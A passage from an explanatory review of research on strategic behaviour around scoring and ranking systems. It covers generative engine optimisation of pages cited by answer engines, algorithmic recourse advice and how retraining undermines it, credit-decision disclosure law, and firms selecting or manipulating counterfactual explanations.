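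Google also rates ads and writes parts of them. Its advice for raising an ad's Ad Strength rating includes turning on "text customization", a feature that adds Google's own text to the ad. This text counts towards the rating, so an advertiser can improve her rating by letting Google write part of her ad.

Hao and colleagues review earlier research in which the same scoring models guide both designers and automated ad generators. Designers can use the scores as feedback on drafts. Generators can use them to discard weak versions early, to search for good combinations of components, or as training labels in place of human ratings. Some generators also update continually on data from live ads. Hao and colleagues suggest connecting Pinterest's own selection system more closely with ad generation, but the experiments described above did not test this.

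If a generator learns from clicks on its own ads, each round of training changes the data for the next. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama only once, on historical data, and propose repeatedly training it on the results of its ads as a next step. They also list the diversity of ads across the platform as future work.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues measure how much a platform's own suggestions have changed the data its predictors learn from, and Google's help pages give no figure for this. The claim that advice to advertisers makes features less informative, as in the "free delivery" example, is therefore an inference from how the systems work. A platform could test it by withholding suggestions from a random group of advertisers and checking whether the recommended features stayed more informative in that group's ads than in other advertisers' ads.

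### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Search engines that answer questions with a language model cite some of the pages they find, which gives publishers a new reason to edit their pages. Editing a page to make it more likely to be cited is known as generative engine optimisation. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many publishers do this repeatedly.

They used documents from six areas: retail, video games, books, web pages, news and debate. Each area had 20 queries with 5 to 10 documents per query. Different language models did the ranking, the rewriting and the judging of quality. Each of the 20 rounds went as follows:

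1. The ranking model ordered the documents for each query five times, with the documents shuffled, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. They measured 25 features of every document, such as its length, readability and number of citations. A regression then identified the five features that best distinguished the top 10% from the rest.
3. The rewriting model edited a random 29% or so of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions were to preserve the facts.

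The judging model scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness at the start and after every fifth round. Gao and colleagues then calculated how closely these scores correlated with the documents' similarity to the winners' profile. A correlation of 1 would mean that the documents most like the winners always scored highest, and 0 would mean no relationship.

The correlation fell in all six areas over the 20 rounds, by 0.068 on average. In three areas, the researchers also ran a control in which the rewriting model aimed for randomly chosen features:

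| Change in the correlation | Winners' features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Rewriting itself therefore explains only part of the fall. The result resembles the example of the copied phrase, in which weaker ads acquired the surface features of good ones. But similarity to the winners was never a good guide to quality. In news, the relationship between the two was only 0.164 before it fell to 0.060. Gao and colleagues also compared quality with closeness to the profile, which is not quite the same as rank.

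The documents did not generally get worse, as average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. They also did not become much more alike, although the simulation's full name includes the word "homogenization". The 25 features distinguished the winners better at the end than at the beginning, the opposite of what happens with the copied phrase. One reason may be that most documents did not change in any given round. Another possible reason is that each area had only about 10 to 20 winners, few enough for a regression with 25 features to fit them partly by chance.

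The simulation never retrains the ranking model, so it resembles a firm that keeps its old model while applicants respond to it. The simulated publishers also get much clearer information than real ones, because the regression covers every document and its rank. Human ratings of a sample of documents correlated moderately with the judging model's ratings (0.58). In a separate check, documents that a model cited in its answers outranked uncited ones about 85% of the time, which supports using rank as a stand-in for citations. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented information in 3.4% of them.

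Gao and colleagues place their work within research on competitive search, which studies publishers who revise documents to improve their rank. Some recent studies also replace the publishers with language models. These simulations can easily run many rounds, but human publishers may edit differently or give up sooner.

### When competitors optimise too

Publishers gain less visibility from editing their content when other publishers edit theirs too. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, tested this with 1,000 queries and five documents for each. They rewrote one document and varied how many of the other four they also rewrote, from none to all. They scored visibility by how much of a generated answer cites the document, giving more weight to earlier sentences. The score behaves like a percentage share, since an unedited document among four other unedited ones scores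 about 20.

The researchers compared 15 simple strategies, such as adding quotations or statistics, with more elaborate methods. Their own method reads all the competing documents before it chooses a combination of strategies. The table shows some of the scores with one of the two language models they used to generate answers:

| Method | No competitors edited | Average over all levels of competition |
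|---|---|---|
| No editing | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Adding quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Adding statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| AgenticGEO, an earlier method | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Sourirajan and colleagues' method | 32.6 | 29.9 |

Every method scored lower when more competitors edited. When all four edited, documents edited with a single strategy scored below 20, so their publishers would have been better off if nobody had edited. The score of Sourirajan and colleagues' method fell least, by 11.4% between no competition and full competition.

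The advantage over doing nothing shrank much less. Adding quotations gave an advantage of 1.9 points when no competitors had edited and 1.6 points on average across all levels of competition. For statistics, the advantage rose from 3.1 to 3.7. Each publisher therefore has a good reason to edit regardless of what the others do, even though they cannot all increase their share of the same answer. Publishers are in a similar position to the applicants in Liu, Garg and Borgs's model of admissions, who all worked harder for the same chances.

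The edits also lowered the answers' score for faithfulness to the original text, from 8.3 with unedited documents to 4.9 with the new method, although the answers covered more of the key points. Sourirajan and colleagues argue that this measure counts any added material as unfaithful, including true facts. The low score is therefore a warning sign, but it does not measure how much of the added material was false.

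Repeated editing may never settle down. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who each want to maximise

share of the credit − λ × (distance from the original document)

where λ sets the cost of moving away from what the publisher first wanted to write. The platform gives credit to documents that are close to its answer. But the answer is partly an average of the documents, so an edit can also move the target.

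Dekel and colleagues prove that when the closest document gets all the credit, in some cases there is no stable outcome, so at least one publisher always has a reason to edit again. A tiny change can switch all the credit from one publisher to another, much as a small change in score can flip a decision at a cutoff. Sharing the credit more smoothly does not guarantee stability, though in simulations the edits usually settled. Only a fairly narrow group of rules guaranteed stability, and stable rules were sometimes worse for publishers and users overall.

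### Explaining a ranking to an author

An author whose page ranks eleventh might want recourse in the ordinary sense, a small edit that would bring it into the top ten. Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues (2023), in *CREDENCE*, present a tool that comes close to this. It treats the ranking model as a black box and explains the position of a document in four ways:

- It finds the fewest sentences whose removal would push the document out of the top results.
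- It finds words that would raise the document's rank if the user added them to the search query.
- It finds similar documents that the model left out of the top results.
- It lets the user edit the document and see its new rank.

The first explanation lowers the document's rank, which is the opposite of what recourse would do. The second changes the search, which an author cannot control. The editing page is the most useful to an author because she can try changes until one succeeds. But she has to think of the changes herself, and the result holds only while the model and the competing documents stay the same.

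Rorseth and colleagues' main example shows what an author might learn from their tool. A false article about microchips in vaccines ranks third for the search "covid outbreak". Removing the two sentences that contain both search words drops it to eleventh. The tool also finds a near copy of the article outside the top ten, probably because it lacks the words "covid" and "outbreak". The copy's author might therefore add both words, and her article could then reach the top ten without becoming any more accurate.

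Rorseth and colleagues designed CREDENCE to help users understand a ranking model, and their paper describes a demonstration, not a trial with content authors. An explanation like this could still help whoever runs the search engine, because it shows that the ranking depends heavily on two words anyone can add.

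## Ways to give advice that stays reliable

An advertiser can see within a day whether an edit worked, but a rejected borrower may need a year to find out whether following advice did. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make advice reliable before anyone acts on it. Most of their proposals change only the advice. Others also change the decision rule, or commit the firm to accepting people who follow the advice.

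### Advising only real improvement

Improvement-focused recourse, which König and colleagues proposed in 2022, recommends the least costly action that gives a person a high enough chance of becoming qualified. The difficulty is in estimating that chance. The more accurate version of the method needs the full equations of a causal model and works in three steps:

1. Infer from the person's record what the unrecorded influences on her probably are.
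2. Set the features she would change to their new values.
3. Run the equations forward and calculate how often she ends up qualified.

Since nobody knows whether a rejected person was really unqualified, the method does this calculation for both possibilities and weights the results by her original score.

The clinic example shows what the first step adds. A patient has a long-term score of −1 and an examination score of −2. On average, half of that one-point gap reflects unrecorded influences on her safety. If therapy raised her long-term score to 0.5 and those influences persisted, her chance of being safe would be 50%.

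The simpler version, which needs only the causal graph, cannot use her bad examination result because therapy also affects that score. It estimates her chance at 69%.

A chance of being qualified is not yet a chance of being accepted. König and colleagues connect the two for models that score people accurately after they act, so that the average score of people who follow the advice equals their chance γ of being qualified. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, the cutoff. If a share η of them are accepted, γ can be no larger than η + (1 − η)t, which gives

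η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With a cutoff of 50%, advice that aims for a 95% chance of being qualified guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, while advice that aims for 60% guarantees only 20%. The adviser therefore has to aim well above the cutoff, which is one reason this kind of advice takes so much effort.

The firm's ordinary model is accurate enough for this guarantee in the graph-only version, provided that no unrecorded factor influences several variables at once. It may not be accurate enough in the version with full equations, because the adviser has used the person's old record and the model uses only her new one. König and colleagues therefore propose a separate predictor for returning applicants that uses both records and the action taken. This predictor is much harder to estimate, and in their simulations the ordinary model accepted people about as reliably, so they suggest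 the ordinary model as a cautious fallback.

Scoring returning applicants separately would also have helped in the degree example, where 79 new graduates were enough to make the refitted model reject 500 earlier ones. The earlier graduates would have kept their score of 55%. But the firm would then treat two people with identical current records differently because it had once rejected one of them, and that person might reasonably resent it.

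The method did well in the retraining simulations described earlier, but they gave it the correct causal model. König and colleagues list several obstacles, including the lack of such models, causes that run in a circle, and targets with no precise meaning, such as being a good hire.

### Learning from earlier applicants

A firm without a causal graph could instead observe which advice worked. *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. Rejected applicants arrive one at a time, and the program advises each to match one of up to 200 profiles that the model accepts. The more effort a change takes, the less likely the applicant is to make it. If she does, the program later records whether she repaid her loan.

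For each of these profiles, the program keeps an estimated success rate and adds a bonus if few people have tried that profile. It multiplies the total by the probability that this person would act on the advice, and recommends the profile with the highest score. Kanamori and colleagues prove that the average result approaches the best possible one as more people pass through. A second version also learns how likely people are to act, but has no such guarantee.

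They tested both versions on data about credit card defaults, diabetes and criminal reoffending, with 1,000 rejected people in each run. Both led to more improvement than two existing methods, and their advice got better as feedback accumulated. However, the tests gave each person the outcome of someone in the data who already had the recommended profile, with some noise added. An applicant who ran the GitHub script would have received an honest programmer's outcome, so the tests cannot show whether the program detects gaming.

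In real use, the program might stop recommending an active GitHub profile, even without a causal graph. If the firm hired people who had run the script and they did badly, the estimated success rate for active GitHub users would fall, and the recommendation would change. But the estimate depends only on the profile people end up with, so it would mix those who wrote real code with those who ran the script.

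Delay is a more serious obstacle, as Kanamori and colleagues acknowledge. The program counts a result as a failure if it has not arrived within a set number of rounds (ten in the main tests), but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then, the program's advice is mostly guesswork, so the first people it advises get less reliable advice.

### Choosing the rule and the explanations together

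In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) let the firm plan its advice around how people will respond. The firm selects at most k accepted profiles to use as explanations. This limit protects its trade secrets, since someone posing as many different applicants could otherwise work out the whole decision rule. The firm shows each rejected person one profile, and she changes to match it if acceptance is worth the effort. Among the profiles she would be willing to match, the firm picks the one with the highest chance of a good outcome, even if another would be easier to reach.

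The firm wants to maximise the average of

π(x) (P(Y = 1 | x) − γ)

Here π(x) is 1 if the firm accepts profile x and 0 otherwise, and γ is now the chance of success at which the firm breaks even.

Finding the best k explanations is NP-hard, because a solution would also solve the set cover problem, which involves covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible. Here, each explanation corresponds to the set of people willing to move to it. Explanations have diminishing returns, since a new one adds less when the others already reach many of the same people. A simple greedy method therefore works fairly well. It starts with no explanations and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the firm's average gain, and the result is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

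The firm can gain more by changing its decision rule at the same time. Suppose it breaks even on applicants with a 50% chance of success, and 100 applicants each have a 55% chance. Accepting them is worth 100 × 0.05, or 5 units. If they could all reach a profile with a 90% chance, rejecting them first and advising them to move there would be worth 40 units. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the best rule turns away people the firm could profitably accept whenever one of the explanations would lead them to a profile with a higher chance of success. For the joint choice of rule and explanations, a randomised version of the greedy method guarantees about 37% of the best value.

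The researchers tested two methods, one that chose better explanations and one that also changed the decision rule, against giving no explanations, those easiest to act on or a varied set. On records from the lending platform LendingClub and on credit card data, both methods earned the lender more, and the advantage of the joint method grew as changes became easier to make. On the credit card data, better explanations alone left most people's chances of repaying unchanged, whereas changing the rule as well led many to improve theirs. The gains persisted when applicants sometimes shared their explanations with one another. In one run, none of the explanations suited people over 60 until the researchers required some for every age group.

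All of this assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same when people change their profiles. If the 100 applicants reach the better profile by gaming, the firm earns the same 5 units as if it had accepted them at once, and their effort is wasted. If people with a 20% chance of a positive outcome game their way to that profile, the firm loses 30 units per 100 of them.

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) also has the firm plan for applicants' responses, but here the applicants are uncertain about the rule. The firm commits in advance to a policy for recommending actions, and an applicant follows a recommendation only if it makes sense given what she believes about the rule. With the best such policy, neither side is worse off on average, and the firm is sometimes much better off.

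### Leaving a margin for changes to the model

Advice that takes people barely past the decision boundary fails easily, so an obvious remedy is to send them further. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, were the first to calculate how much further. Their method, ROAR, looks for the profile x″ that minimises

max over δ in Δ of loss(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

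M_δ is the model after a change δ to its parameters, and Δ is the set of changes the adviser considers plausible. The loss is high when the changed model is unlikely to accept x″, and λ sets how much weight the person's effort gets. The algorithm finds the change in Δ that would most harm the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing.

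If a score is linear and its weights can move by a total distance of ρ, the worst change lowers a person's score by ρ times the length of her feature vector, so she has to clear the cutoff by that margin. For more complicated models, ROAR uses a linear approximation near the person.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method much as Rawal and colleagues had tested earlier ones, by generating advice from one model and checking it against a second model trained on different data. For logistic regression, the table gives the share of advice that still worked, then the average effort, measured as the total change in a person's features.

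| Data for the second model | Wachter and colleagues' method | Ustun and colleagues' method | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected German credit records | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Small-business loans from another period | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Pupils at a different school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

The gain in reliability is large. Upadhyay and colleagues also report that ROAR doesn't require substantially more effort, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures, in which it required between two and nearly four times as much effort as Ustun and colleagues' method. With a neural network on the German data, 22% of ROAR's advice failed even under the original model, probably because the linear approximation was poor.

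In *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) object that planning for the worst case can demand unrealistic effort. Their method draws a straight line that approximates the boundary near the person, moves the line into the accepted region, and then runs an ordinary search for the nearest profile beyond it. Moving the line further makes the advice more reliable but harder to follow, and they argue that no single setting suits everyone.

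A blanket margin is also wasteful when the change is predictable, such as a steady rise in wages. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025) forecast the trend instead, which requires a good estimate of how the population changes over time. For neural networks, it is hard even to check whether advice would stay valid under every plausible change. In *Rigorous probabilistic guarantees for robust counterfactual explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues prove that this check is NP-complete, so they offer a guarantee that holds with high probability.

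*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) replaces small parameter changes with a list of rival models of similar accuracy, which can be of entirely different types. The algorithm gives each model a weight and finds the best profile under those weights within the person's effort budget. It then increases the weights of the models least favourable to that profile and searches again. Sometimes no profile within the budget satisfies every model. Success became less likely as the models became more diverse.

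### Why a margin may not cover the shift that advice causes

König and colleagues point out that work on robust recourse has overlooked the shift that people cause by following the advice. Neither ROAR's tests nor those by Rawal and colleagues included this shift.

ROAR allows for model changes in every direction, including the one the advice causes, so its margin covers that shift if it is small enough. But the size of the shift depends on how many people follow the advice, and the adviser has to set the margin beforehand. In the tests on real data, ROAR was set to allow for parameter changes of at most 0.1. In the one-feature example, a single refit cut the weight on GitHub activity from 1 to 0.5, and to 0.1 when people gamed the model more strongly. If a refit removes the weight altogether, making more commits will not help.

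A larger margin also moves the people who follow the advice to a new profile, where they again lower the share of people who are qualified. Suppose the cutoff is 60% and the people who follow the advice have only a 20% chance of being qualified. As calculated earlier, a profile with a score of 80% stays accepted until newcomers make up more than a third of the people who have it. For a profile with a score of 95%, the limit is 47%. No margin can protect the advice once newcomers make up more than half, because the profile would then fall below the cutoff even if everyone who originally had it was qualified.

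The margin can even backfire, because very high-scoring profiles may be rare. For example, an 80% profile shared by 200 people can absorb 100 newcomers, while a perfect profile shared by only 50 people can absorb 50.

The limit disappears only if the advice makes newcomers as likely to be qualified as the people they join. A margin is therefore useful when added to advice that leads to real improvement, but it is a poor substitute for such advice.

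### Promising to honour the advice

The firm could also leave the advice as it is and guarantee the result. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a firm could contract to give a person the outcome she wants if she meets the stated conditions within a set period. Ferrario and Loi (2020) observed in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* that nobody had worked out the terms of such contracts, or how a company could manage them if hundreds of customers requested explanations every six months.

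A promise to judge returning applicants by the old model would be broader than a contract, which covers only the change the firm recommended. The firm would have to accept any returning applicant who reached the old model's cutoff, whatever they had changed.

Ferrario and Loi propose that firms use their past explanations when they retrain a model, so that the new model learns to accept the profiles the firms recommended. This benefits more people than a contract would, because it favours everyone with those profiles, including people who received no advice. It also trains the model on successes that nobody has observed. Altmeyer and colleagues' simulations used similar labels, and the standard for acceptance loosened over time.

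If a firm promises to honour its advice, the firm bears the loss when the advice is bad, instead of the applicant. The lender in the earlier example gains or loses £1,000 on each loan, so it loses £60,000 if it accepts 100 people who gamed its model and 80 of them default. If it refits the model and rejects them, it loses nothing, but they have wasted their effort. If it honours its advice, it takes the loss, and the 80 borrowers have a default on their records. The lender could recover its loss by charging £60 more to each of 1,000 other borrowers who never needed advice.

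Promising that advice will still work later also encourages more people to game. Suppose an interview is worth six weeks of effort to an applicant. If she thinks the advice has an even chance of still working when she reapplies, she will spend at most three weeks following it. With a guarantee she will spend up to six, so applicants up to twice as far below the cutoff will act.

An expiry date limits the firm's exposure, but a short one can favour gaming. A one-year promise would leave time for the ten weeks of commits in the hiring example but expire before anyone finished the 80-week degree.

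Whether a firm would keep its promise voluntarily depends on whether the recommended change benefits the firm. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models a firm that does benefit when applicants complete the change. The firm offers recourse only where accepting those who complete it is at least as profitable as rejecting them, so it has no reason to break its promise. Rejecting those who do not complete the change is a harder commitment to keep, because some of them were close enough to acceptance that the firm would profit from accepting them anyway. Applicants who expected this would have less reason to make the change.

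When places are limited, keeping the promise to one applicant means turning away another. Suppose the university with 40 scholarships promised one to any of the 60 rejected applicants who reached the old cutoff. If 20 of them did, it would have to turn away 20 people with higher scores. If all 60 did, it would have to break at least 20 promises or fund more scholarships.

### Comparing the remedies

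The table also includes the learned target scores of Ceccon and colleagues, which were designed for competition.

| Remedy | Knowledge required | Burden on the applicant | Protection against gaming | Protection against retraining | Protection against competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only improvement | Causal graph or full equations | Often heavy | Strong if the causal model is right | Good, with exceptions such as the degree example | None |
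| Learn from earlier outcomes | Results for people who followed advice | Moderate, but early advice is unreliable | Possible but untested | Little tested | None |
| Choose rule and explanations together | Costs of changes and chances of success | Heavier than the easiest change | None | Only if people really improve | None |
| Add a margin | Likely size of model changes | Two to four times the easiest change in ROAR's tests | None | Good for small changes | Some, if few others do the same |
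| Learn a target score | Records or simulations of people reapplying | Heavier when competition is strong | None | Untested | Good in simulations |
| Honour the advice | A record of each promise | No more than the original advice | None, but the firm bears much of the cost | Full until the promise expires | Full for the holder, at other applicants' expense |

Some of these remedies work better together. If a lender promises loans only for changes that give people a 95% chance of repaying, on average 95 of every 100 people who make those changes will repay. The lender gains £90,000 instead of losing £60,000, and applicants can rely on the advice while the promise lasts.

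The 95% estimate is the weak point because it depends on causal knowledge that few lenders have. A lender could gain some of that knowledge by honouring a limited number of promises and comparing the repayments with its estimate before making the same promise to thousands more.

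## How much to disclose, and whose interests the advice serves

A firm could avoid giving unreliable advice by not giving any. The usual argument for secrecy is that people cannot game a rule they do not know, and disclosure did make predictions less accurate in the Kenyan experiment. Firms also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since competitors could copy a published model.

People who do not know a rule still act on guesses about it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit score with a secret formula. A campaign collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the formula.

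Secrecy also lets mistakes persist. A borrower whose file wrongly lists a default is unlikely to correct it if she never learns that the default counted against her. Under secrecy, people with well-informed friends or money for a consultant will also guess the rule better than others.

### When hiding the rule makes a firm less accurate

Ghalme and colleagues extend Hardt and colleagues' game to a firm that has already made its rule f stricter to allow for gaming, but keeps it secret. People look at some past applicants and the decisions they received, form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and change their features to satisfy the estimate. The "price of opacity" is

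err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the firm's error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, and the second is its error rate when they know it. If the difference is positive, secrecy reduces the firm's accuracy.

In the earlier GitHub example, an interview was worth six weeks of effort, so raising the cutoff from 10 weeks of commits to 16 kept out everyone with fewer than 10 real weeks. Suppose only people with at least 10 are capable. If the firm hides the new cutoff and applicants believe it is 15, they stop at 15, and the firm rejects every capable applicant who started below 16. If they believe it is 17, the only capable applicants who give up are those who started with 10 to 11 weeks, while others do up to a week more than necessary. A guess slightly too low therefore does much more damage than one slightly too high.

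Ghalme and colleagues prove that when an applicant's wrong guess about a secret rule changes the decision, it always turns an acceptance into a rejection. Whether this hurts the firm's accuracy depends on how many of the affected applicants deserved acceptance. The firm would have wrongly accepted the undeserving ones under a disclosed rule, so their share of all applicants cannot exceed err(f, f), the error rate under disclosure. If the affected group's share is more than twice err(f, f), most of its members deserved acceptance, and secrecy raises the error rate.

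Secrecy can also help. If the firm had left its cutoff at 10 and disclosed it, everyone with more than 4 weeks could have gamed their way in. With the same cutoff kept secret, some of them would have guessed wrong and been rejected. Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price of opacity in one of their simulations. Their work is mainly a warning to firms that raise the cutoff and then hide it, because capable applicants have to do extra work without knowing how much.

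They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website. When simulated borrowers knew the stricter rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary model judging people who did not game (84%). When each borrower had only a few examples to learn from, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. It was still about 4 points lower when each had 4,096 examples, far more than a real borrower could collect.

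Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also simulate borrowers who learned from their friends and friends' friends. One user already qualified for a loan, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and lost the loan. Another user, with a better mix of contacts, correctly inferred that she did not need to change anything.

The study is limited as evidence about lending because it measures accuracy against Prosper's own credit grades, not repayment, and simulates people's responses. In Kenya, where the responses were real, disclosure made even the robust rules less accurate, perhaps because the rewards had no cutoff for people to miss narrowly. Ghalme and colleagues also compare only full disclosure with none, and recourse falls between the two.

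### What the law requires

Some firms cannot legally keep their reasons secret. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), a lender must give its actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one, though in practice it lists no more than four. It does not have to explain how a factor counted, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

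The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Providing a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

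Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and applies when a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for firms, notes that the article also applies when a human makes the decision based on the system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions.

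The start date of this right is disputable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, including those used in employment and education. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, separate from the main duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, so a lender might argue that it does not apply until the rules for those systems take effect. A rejected borrower therefore cannot safely rely on it before December 2027.

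### A reason is not the same as advice

These laws give people a right to reasons or explanations. None of them requires a firm to give advice that will work.

An invented scorecard shows the difference. A lender awards points for three things and accepts anyone with at least 70.

| | Repayment history | Income | Card accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average among people who just passed | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
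| Rejected applicant | 25 | 27 | 10 | 62 |

The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests identifying the factors on which an applicant scores furthest below the average for applicants who just passed. By that method, the main reason for her refusal is her repayment history, which may take years to improve. If opening another card account would add 8 points, a counterfactual explanation would probably recommend that instead. This advice would give her a quicker remedy, but it would leave out the main reason for the refusal and lead her to game the model.

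Under the ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm may be able to meet its duty to explain a decision with a statement much like a counterfactual explanation. But such a statement concerns a decision the firm has already made, so it does not oblige the firm to accept the applicant next year, when it may be using a different model.

### What the adviser has to assume

Even a lender that wants to help has to make assumptions about an applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses income and length of employment. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that she needs to earn more. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment resets to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise instead, both features improve, so she needs a smaller raise than the lender said. She may not know that length of employment matters, because the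 explanation mentioned only income.

The lender also needs a common scale for comparing different changes, and it usually bases one on the spread of its training data. A year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income on one lender's scale and $10,000 on another's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither scale would reflect how hard the changes are for her. The lenders also wouldn't know about her other plans. If she were about to change jobs for better health insurance, staying in her current job to qualify for a loan would mean giving up that insurance.

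Barocas and colleagues also question three common assumptions about the model: that it stays the same, that moving further in the recommended direction always helps, and that its only outputs are yes and no. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who goes past that range could end up worse off. Lenders set interest rates as well as accepting or refusing applicants.

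An adviser has discretion over which changes to mention. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, which earns the lender more, without mentioning that a different change would qualify her for a loan at a lower rate.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. To tailor its advice, the lender would have to collect private information about the applicant's health, family and plans. It could offer several explanations, or a tool for testing changes, but each answer would reveal more of the model. Barocas and colleagues propose that the law at least require firms to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, like the one that obliges lawyers to act in their clients' interests. Such a duty would address the interest-rate problem, but a well-meaning lender could still give advice that fails.

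### Explanation hacking

The adviser has this discretion because a single decision can have many explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides them into two basic forms. Explanations of the first form are concise but do not exist for every decision, while those of the second always exist but may be very numerous.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that this abundance lets firms search for whichever explanation suits them. They compare the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

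In their main example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mostly because of her age. She would have got the loan if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. Recourse methods exclude changes that people can't make, such as becoming younger, to spare them useless advice. She therefore hears only about her debt and income, and never learns the main reason for the refusal, which she might have been able to contest. In this case, the restriction also protects the bank from a complaint.

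Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that advice can shift responsibility onto the person who receives it. They imagine a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the builder ignored safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls. They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, by identifying the factors that mattered most. They also say that firms should choose and register their method in advance and keep to it even when a person would prefer a different explanation.

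The best reply is that a rejected person usually wants the loan more than an explanation of the model, and that she has a claim to usable advice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argued in 2020 that people need to make long-term plans, and can do so only if they know which steps will achieve their goals. An institution with power over those plans therefore owes them this knowledge. Learning that her age counted against her might help the 65-year-old in a dispute with the bank, but the advice about debt and income might get her the loan.

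Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They do not object to advice as long as the firm also gives its main reasons and calls the advice a recommendation instead of an explanation. This seems right, because the two statements serve different needs and a lender can provide both. But a lender could still register a method that already serves its own interests, such as one that chooses the explanations that earn it the most. The argument from planning also supports only advice that works. If retraining the model will make the advice ineffective, a person who plans around it may be worse off than one who received none.

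### Easier advice for a favoured group

A firm could also favor one group in the advice it gives. Auditors sometimes check a model's fairness by comparing how much effort the advice demands from, say, men and women. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a model can pass this test and still let its owner give one group advice that is much easier to follow.

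Many common methods search step by step from a person's record and may stop before finding the easiest change. Slack and colleagues built models for which the ordinary search found similarly demanding changes for two groups. When they slightly altered the favoured group's records before the search, it found much easier changes for that group. The table shows the average effort required under Wachter and colleagues' method, on the researchers' own scale. In the crime data, which describe American communities, the favoured group is communities without a Black majority. In the credit data, it is men.

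| | Other group | Favoured group, ordinary search | Favoured group, altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime data | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| German credit data | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

Across four search methods, the alteration made the advice about 2 to 20 times easier to follow. The models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

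Adding random noise to the starting point of the search reduced the largest advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, though that model was also less accurate. Smaller models and searches over fewer features were also harder to manipulate. The experiments used only neural networks and assumed that the owner knew the auditor's method. They show that this kind of deception is possible but do not show whether any lender has tried it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, writing three years later, set aside such deliberate manipulation. In the hacking they describe, a firm only has to choose among true explanations, so it needs no specially built model.

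### Explanations sold with advertising

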